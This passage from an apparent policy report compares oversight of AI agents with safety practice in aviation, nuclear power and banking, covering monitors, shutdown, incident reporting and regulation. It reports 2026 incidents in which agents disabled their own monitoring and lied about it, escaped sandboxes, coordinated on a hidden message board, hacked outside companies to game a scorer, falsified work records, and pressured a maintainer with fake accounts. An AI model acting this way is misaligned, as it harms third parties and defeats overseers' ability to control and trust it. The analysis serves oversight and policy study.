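Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026 the company disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine coding work had weakened the systems monitoring them. One of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" and couldn't determine whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade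 monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

An agent shouldn't have permission to change its own monitor. The employer can also treat silence from the monitor as an alarm. For example, the payment system could require a signal from the monitor every minute and hold all payments when the signal stops.

### Why stopping is harder than switching off

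Suppose the finance manager stops the assistant just after it submits a payment but before it updates the ledger. The bank sends the money, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and whoever takes over may pay it again. A database can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but the office can't do that across its ledger, its bank and a supplier's inbox. It needs a way to reverse each action that can be reversed, such as recalling a payment or restoring an entry. Google Cloud proposes "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. Restarting the assistant would also be safer if each payment had a unique reference that the bank refused to accept twice.

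Stopping the main program may not stop everything it started. The assistant might have given three supplier queries to subagents and scheduled a batch of payments for six o'clock. The employer needs a list of these tasks and should also cancel the credentials they use, so that any task missing from the list loses access too. Casper and Mindermann leave the safe retirement of agents, including subagents and background tasks, to future work.

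A stopped agent also needs a safe state to return to. For the office assistant, that means no payment is in progress, the ledger matches the bank's records, and new invoices wait in a queue. Some tasks have no safe state in the middle. An agent that stops halfway through updating a company's servers may do more damage than one that finishes. Developers of such agents should mark the points where stopping is safe and provide a way to reach the nearest one.

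An agent can act faster than a person can intervene. An attacker who makes the assistant send £5,000 every ten seconds reaches the £100,000 daily cap in 200 seconds. A manager who takes 15 minutes to respond to an alert prevents none of that day's loss.

### Automatic shutdown and operating limits in nuclear plants

A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as power and pressure with preset limits, and shuts the reactor down automatically if any measurement crosses its limit. In most pressurised water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods, which stops the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure also drops them, so the mechanism tends to fail safely.

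Many nuclear plants use four separate measuring channels and shut down when any two detect a problem. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real problem and a 1% chance of giving a false alarm. If the channels fail independently, the system misses about 1 in 250,000 problems and has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false alarm. Voting would help much less with four AI monitors if they ran on the same model and made the same mistakes.

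Nuclear plants must also shut down when required safety equipment is out of service for too long, even if nothing else has gone wrong. US licences set the deadlines. Under the standard terms for many plants, the operator has 72 hours to repair a failed emergency diesel generator before it must begin shutting down the reactor. The employer could write a similar rule for the clerk's daily check of payments against orders. If the clerk is away and nobody takes over, the assistant can run for one more day and must then go back to drafting payments for approval.

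Stopping an agent can leave urgent work undone, such as paying wages due that afternoon. Similarly, a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima Daiichi, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but all three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

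US stock exchanges pause all trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading pauses for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading pauses for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m. The 7% level triggered a pause on four days in March 2020. A pause gives people time to check what is happening and find money or buyers, and because it is automatic, nobody has to decide during a panic whether to call one.

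Badly chosen trigger levels can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause in trading when its main index moved 5% and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. The levels were so close together that after the first pause, investors had reason to sell quickly before trading halted for the day. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the scheme.

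The employer could pause the assistant for review when payments reach £80,000 in a day, and stop it at £100,000. But market-wide circuit breakers also deal with a problem that no single office can detect. If a bad model update causes one mistaken payment in each of 10,000 offices, none of them will see anything alarming. The assistant's supplier could notice the pattern and pause payments everywhere, if its customers report errors promptly and have agreed to let it intervene.

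### A simple controller in reserve

Aerospace engineers use the term runtime assurance more narrowly than Casper and Mindermann. In their usage, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks that it stays within safe limits. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, a simpler, thoroughly verified controller takes over. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a related system for preventing crashes into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash and the pilot doesn't react in time, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. It waits until almost the last moment so that it rarely interferes with normal flying. The system has saved at least ten pilots since 2014.

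This arrangement is attractive for agents because engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the backup are reliable, not the complex part. In the accounts office, the backup could be a short program that pays wages, rent and other regular bills to fixed accounts and queues everything else. The backup has to take over while it can still do its job. If £20,000 of regular bills are due and the bank's daily cap is £100,000, it must take over before the assistant has paid out more than £80,000.

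A person is a less dependable backup. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised crew let an otherwise sound aircraft stall. All 228 people aboard died. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The person who must then decide may not have followed the work for hours. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such reviews work better when people have time to prepare than when an alarm brings them in halfway through.

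Like spending limits, an automatic switch to a backup works best when a program can measure the danger. For emails that might reveal confidential information, the office would have to rely on a person or another model to judge the risk, or stop the assistant from writing to outsiders at all.

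## Reporting and investigating incidents

Suppose a new style of forged invoice fools the office assistant, and the bank's daily cap limits the loss. The office now knows about the forgery, but thousands of other offices running the same assistant don't, and neither does its developer unless somebody reports it. Aviation, nuclear power and banking all have ways to share such knowledge, some of them created after disasters that an earlier warning might have prevented. For AI agents, reporting is mostly voluntary, and lawmakers designed the few existing reporting duties for severe harm.

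### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low an air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

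The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the next year, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its analysts remove identifying details before they add a report to a public database. They also alert the FAA or an airport to urgent hazards.

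The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it still waives the penalty for anyone who reported within ten days, as long as the violation wasn't deliberate and the person has no other violation in the past five years. A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

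Voluntary reports can't show how often pilots make mistakes, because a rise in reports may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to report them. A similar system for AI agents would not supply the missing failure rates either.

### Investigating without assigning blame

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. Courts and regulators deal with blame separately. Countries must also investigate when a larger aircraft nearly has an accident, which the rules call a serious incident.

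In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, partly because the government's own air traffic controllers or safety rules can contribute to a crash. The NTSB decides what to examine and can demand records. It relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, who know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and writes the analysis itself. Courts can't admit its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct an investigation.

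The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. The FAA must reply within 90 days to the recommendations it receives. People have sometimes died because a known cause had not yet been fixed, but an investigator that was also the regulator would have to judge rules it had written itself.

### What nuclear plants and banks share

A near miss also preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They recognised the problem after about 20 minutes, before it damaged the reactor. An engineer at the company that designed both plants' reactors warned colleagues that operators elsewhere needed new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, the operators there made much the same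 mistake, and part of the core melted.

The US industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute circulates lessons from one plant to the rest and sends experienced staff from other plants to review each site. Operators worldwide created a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Both keep their reviews largely confidential so that plants will be frank with them. Competing plants still learn from the reviews, but the public learns little.

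Countries also rate nuclear events on a common scale from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it. An event can be rated even if it releases no radioactivity, because the scale also measures how much of a plant's defence in depth failed. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but US regulators rated the event at level 3.

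Although its member banks compete with one another, an association called ORX has pooled their records of losses from fraud, mistakes and system failures since 2002. Each bank reports every loss of €20,000 or more and receives the combined data without the other banks' names. A bank that has never suffered a large payment fraud can use the pool to estimate how often others do. But the pool leaves out near misses that cost nothing, because they fall below the minimum.

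### How OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how much a company can lose by treating a near miss as routine. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended most agents in training and testing to work alone in separate sandboxes, and many to have no internet access. But all the agents got software packages from a shared internal service. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and did not use the monitors that read models' written reasoning elsewhere in the company, so it relied heavily on the sandboxes.

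OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this date, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Were using the shared service as a message board, with administrator access | Followed up an alert and found the board, but advised that the test need not stop |
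| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new board and reached the internet again | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |
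| 21 July | | Disclosed OpenAI's involvement |

Staff first saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before anyone connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 27 June, the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance in early July. They removed the weakness they knew about, and the tests resumed two days after the security incident opened. This looks more like a failure to pass on what staff had detected than a failure to detect it. Similarly, the warning after Davis-Besse was not passed on outside one company.

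Better monitoring might still have helped. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But during its investigation the company improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, so the claim may overstate what the monitors available in July could have done. An alert would also have helped only if it had led to a different response from the one on 27 June.

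OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert about it is false. This reverses the burden of proof and is probably the most valuable change, though it will cause some needless pauses. The company is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop or restart a run.

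### The damage and the outside investigation

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also took credentials for several of its internal systems. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

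The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account at another company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

The best outside account is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.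 The scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not help them.

Agents also looked for ways to alter records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified output, all of it small in scale. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since they aimed most of this effort at the scorer. That is only partly reassuring, because investigators rely on the same records. Aircraft designers deal with this problem by storing flight data in a recorder that the crew can't edit.

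Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Their refusals didn't alert OpenAI's staff, who didn't discover that the company's own agents were involved until they investigated the alert of 19 July. Developers could give agents a simple way to report what other agents are doing, although developers would have to guard against false reports from agents trying to disrupt a rival.

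The outside investigation was narrow by aviation's standards. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied events between 26 June and 13 July, so the first signs in May fell outside their remit. Their remit also excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so many long transcripts to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

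METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in. NTSB investigators don't have to worry that an airline will refuse to take part next time. Wijk and colleagues say this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

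OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders access to more than a thousand transcripts that it could have kept private. The investigators established what the agents did and many of their apparent reasons. But they could not examine why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, which an accident investigator would probably have asked first.

### What the UN panel concluded, and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that people's success in stopping these agents doesn't show that they could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel adds that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and points to incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a model.

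Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models and neglects established rules on corporate liability. OpenAI's timeline gives this objection considerable support, because people decided to let the tests continue on 27 June and to resume them on 7 July, and neither decision depended on an unsolved problem in AI research.

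The panel also worried that the agents had cooperated, hidden their cheating and attacked outsiders without being told to. Similar behaviour could appear even in a company with better oversight, so an investigation needs to examine both the organisation and the model. So far, outsiders have learned much more about the model than about the organisation.

### Other incidents in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and protective filters off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

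Researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Anthropic published a separate assessment and called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AI investigators have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can replay an incident. An evaluator that has kept the model and the test environment can cheaply run the same scenario many times with one condition changed, which is impossible with a real aircraft crash. Because the institute was investigating its own test, its study is better evidence about the model than about the institute's precautions.

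In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Slow detection, slow notification or both could explain the delay. Either way, for about three months OpenAI did not warn the people responsible for the portal to check it.

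By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. A company that searches its old records will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a long list is not good evidence that OpenAI's agents are worse than its competitors'. Penalising OpenAI for the number of cases it published would discourage other companies from searching their records. Mission Local also reports that agents from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

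In September, the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, called for mandatory reporting. OpenAI had notified the agency of activity targeting its system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

### Databases and private channels

Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. The OECD runs one of the best known. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident. These databases can't record an event until somebody makes it public, so Hugging Face couldn't have used one in June to learn what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

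Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, have also agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and that it is unclear how companies use it. The agreement has no obvious role for an office whose AI assistant has paid a forged invoice.

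### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 created a separate duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

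| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; certain deception of the developer |
| First report due | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
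| Starting from | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to METR. For comparison, a US nuclear plant must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events.

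Whether these definitions would catch an agent's near miss or an incident inside a laboratory is easiest to see with examples.

Suppose a hijacked AI office assistant tries to send £2 million to a fraudster and the bank blocks the payment. Neither regime would require a report, because no serious harm has occurred. The office would have no duty to report in any case, since both regimes place that duty on developers of powerful models. The EU code asks for data on related near misses only when a developer reports a serious incident.

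The events at OpenAI in May and June probably wouldn't have had to be reported either. Agents had communicated without permission and reached the internet from inside a laboratory, but nobody had been seriously harmed. SB 53 doesn't exclude internal use, and its fourth category of incident could cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to produce it. A developer could dispute whether cheating in a hacking test meets those conditions.

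Even the breach of Hugging Face did not qualify in California. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Wijk and colleagues later published evidence that agents had tried to alter records of their work, which might have strengthened the case under the law's fourth category. The other categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's lawmakers had narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases involving physical harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press, whereas New York's bill also covered potential harm.

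The EU rules worked somewhat better. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the rules don't require an independent investigation, or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Other developers can therefore remain exposed to the same failure even when a regulator receives a report on time.

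The nuclear scale rates events partly by how many protections failed, which seems a better test for AI incidents than harm alone. The Hugging Face breach would rate fairly low on harm but much higher on failed protections, since the agents got past the isolation, staff misjudged an early alert, the July repairs didn't hold and nobody noticed the attack for days. A reporting rule could cover any event in which an agent defeats a major safeguard, even if nobody suffers a loss. GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents in training, testing and internal use.

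Such a rule would need a threshold for what must be reported. If developers had to report every agent that tried a forbidden web address, the regulator might receive millions of reports and miss the important ones, much as Knight's staff ignored 97 emails. The rule could require prompt individual reports when an agent gets past a major safeguard, and a monthly count of failed attempts.

### Sharing incidents and keeping secrets

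The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is clearly true of rare failures. Suppose a flaw makes an AI office assistant pay an invoice twice once in every 500,000 payments. An office that makes 20,000 payments a year would see this about once in 25 years and would probably call it bad luck. A thousand such offices would see 40 cases a year. Even if they reported only one case in ten, the developer would receive four reports a year, which might be enough to find the cause.

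The Hugging Face breach is weaker support for the panel's argument, because OpenAI had seen enough on its own to stop the tests. Pooling reports across companies won't help much if each company fails to pass warnings up to its own leaders. Still, The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst ones. A shared record of these incidents would have made it harder for OpenAI's responders to treat a message board for agents as a curiosity.

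Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold information, because a detailed report can teach attackers a technique before anyone has repaired the weakness. This justifies a delay, or a confidential report to the affected companies and a regulator, but it doesn't justify keeping the incident secret from everyone. For example, OpenAI told the supplier of its shared service about one vulnerability on 6 July, well before it told the public. Telling Hugging Face promptly carried little of this risk, since Hugging Face was already dealing with the attack.

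An early account may also be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, when other AI executives wanted more detail, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after its first disclosure, which is quick by aviation's standards. Aviation investigators usually publish basic facts within about a month, then take a year or more to explain them. AI companies could likewise start by publishing the dates, the systems affected and the immediate precautions.

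Liability is harder to deal with. California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the breach, and anything the company publishes could help someone sue it. OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, worked partly to assist its lawyers, a common arrangement in the United States that can keep some findings out of court. GovAI recommends trying out a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers that report early and candidly. If the protection is too broad, a developer could report a reckless decision and avoid paying for the damage. Aviation protects reports of honest mistakes, but not reports of accidents, and keeps investigators' conclusions, though not the underlying facts, out of damages suits.

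Commercial secrecy also restricted the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues' private report contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 and removed some figures. A competitor could plausibly learn something about OpenAI's training from such material, but it would learn much less from the fact that staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, or from the reasons they gave for letting the tests continue.

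Removing names from incident reports, as NASA and ORX do, suits the many companies that use agents better than the few that build the most capable ones. An anonymous report from one of thousands of accounts offices reveals little about who sent it. But if a report describes 1,200 agents running on an unreleased model, competitors will guess which of a handful of developers it came from. Companies that use agents could therefore report to a confidential service modelled on NASA's. Developers of the most capable agents need something closer to an accident investigation board, with the power to demand records and choose its own questions, because a promise of anonymity gives them little reason to report voluntarily.

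## Outside checking and enforcement

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, days after its agents had brought down a shared internal service. In aviation, nuclear power and banking, outside authorities can refuse a company permission to start and order it to stop, although they have sometimes used these powers badly. AI developers now have some binding legal duties, but neither EU law nor any US statute requires them to get approval before releasing a model.

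### Who can say no

The FAA approves an airliner's design, the factory's quality system and each aircraft that leaves the factory. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. Afterwards the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet, and the manufacturer needs further approval for any significant change to the design. The rule on design changes would be hard to apply to AI agents, because developers update the underlying models every few months.

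A US nuclear plant needs a licence from the NRC, which also stations inspectors at the plant. Most sites have at least two. They can go almost anywhere on site without notice, and they stay for at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The plants' owners pay for nearly all of this through fees, but an owner can't choose its inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report.

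Bank supervisors examine a bank's books and can make it hold more capital, give up a line of business or remove its managers. Banks also check themselves through "three lines of defence". The first line is the staff who take a risk, who have to manage it. The second is a separate risk and compliance department that challenges them, and the third is the internal auditors, who check both and report to the board. For the office assistant, these roles could go to the accounts team, a security manager who can refuse new permissions, and the company's internal auditor. But all three work for the same company, so they can't replace an outside check.

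### Three failures of oversight

US law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of around 40 oversaw them. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far its new flight-control software could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers didn't know about the change. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did delegated work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

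After the two crashes, Congress introduced penalties for managers who interfere with such employees. It also required the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating checks that depend on those assumptions. Delegation may be unavoidable when most of the experts work for the manufacturer, but the regulator has to know enough to recognise which checks it should do itself.

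Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2008 TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for less than 6. TEPCO treated the figure as hypothetical and gave it to the regulator only four days before the tsunami of March 2011. A parliamentary commission blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japan then set up an independent regulator, whose staff can't go back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the new regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault underneath.

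Before 2008, regulators relied heavily on banks' own risk models. In June 2007 Britain's financial regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, which let the bank hold less capital. The next month Northern Rock announced a 30% increase in its dividend, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The models estimated losses on mortgages, but the bank got into trouble because it could no longer borrow from the markets that funded it. Later rules required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of such stress. They also barred banks from using their own models to reduce their required capital below 72.5% of what a standard formula would require.

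An AI regulator could repeat any of these mistakes. It might leave the difficult checks to the developer's staff, answer to a department that wants the industry to grow, or review the developer's tests carefully without asking what they omit.

### What binds AI developers in December 2026

The binding rules mostly concern models, while the guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary:

| Measure | Whom it mainly covers | Status | Who can block a release |
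|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | In force | The European Commission, but only by restricting or withdrawing a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers of systems for listed uses | Main duties postponed | National authorities, by withdrawing a system |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | Nobody |
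| NIST's work on agents | Developers and users of agents | Voluntary | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models | Before Congress | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of frontier models | Before Congress | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary |

The EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test and secure the models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,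 whichever is higher.

Signatories of the code of practice promise to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, and normally to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find nobody suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but still has to obey the Act.

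The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that screens job applicants would count as a high-risk system, so its deployer would have to keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone those duties until December 2027. The office assistant probably isn't high-risk, because it only pays invoices.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller developers have lighter duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating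 the Frontier* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

AI services generally do not need approval before launch, but China's internet regulator requires many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register first, although much of the assessment concerns prohibited content.

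Singapore's media and technology regulator published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before using it, name the people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and teach users what the agent can and can't do. The employer could use the framework as a checklist for the office assistant, but nobody would inspect the result. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began work on standards for agents, including their security and identity. NIST can't punish anyone for ignoring a standard, but an insurer could make it a condition of cover, or a large customer could write it into a contract.

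Other countries have similar gaps. Qiao and colleagues assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling permissions and deployment, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing information about incidents and near misses.

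### The three proposals before Congress

All three US proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, and Fukushima illustrates the drawback of having one department both promote and regulate an industry. An independent commission like the NRC would take longer to set up but face less pressure to favour the industry.

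Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which she revised in November. In that version, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed private verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

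The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That standard is much vaguer than the NRC's 0.1%, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a developer had met it. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage as SB 53. The breach of Hugging Face fell far below them, so the Secretary could have acted only by arguing that it revealed a much larger danger.

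Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues compare this to formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice, though no statute requires developers to get approval. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent organisations for the checking, so the regulator would need enough experts of its own to avoid ending up in the FAA's position with Boeing.

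The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, a little like the NRC's resident inspectors. They would test models before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a rule that might have benefited Hugging Face.

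The sponsors published an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November. Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

All three proposals focus on frontier developers. An employer that gave its AI office assistant too much access would still answer mainly to general law, such as rules on contracts and personal data.

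### The White House accord

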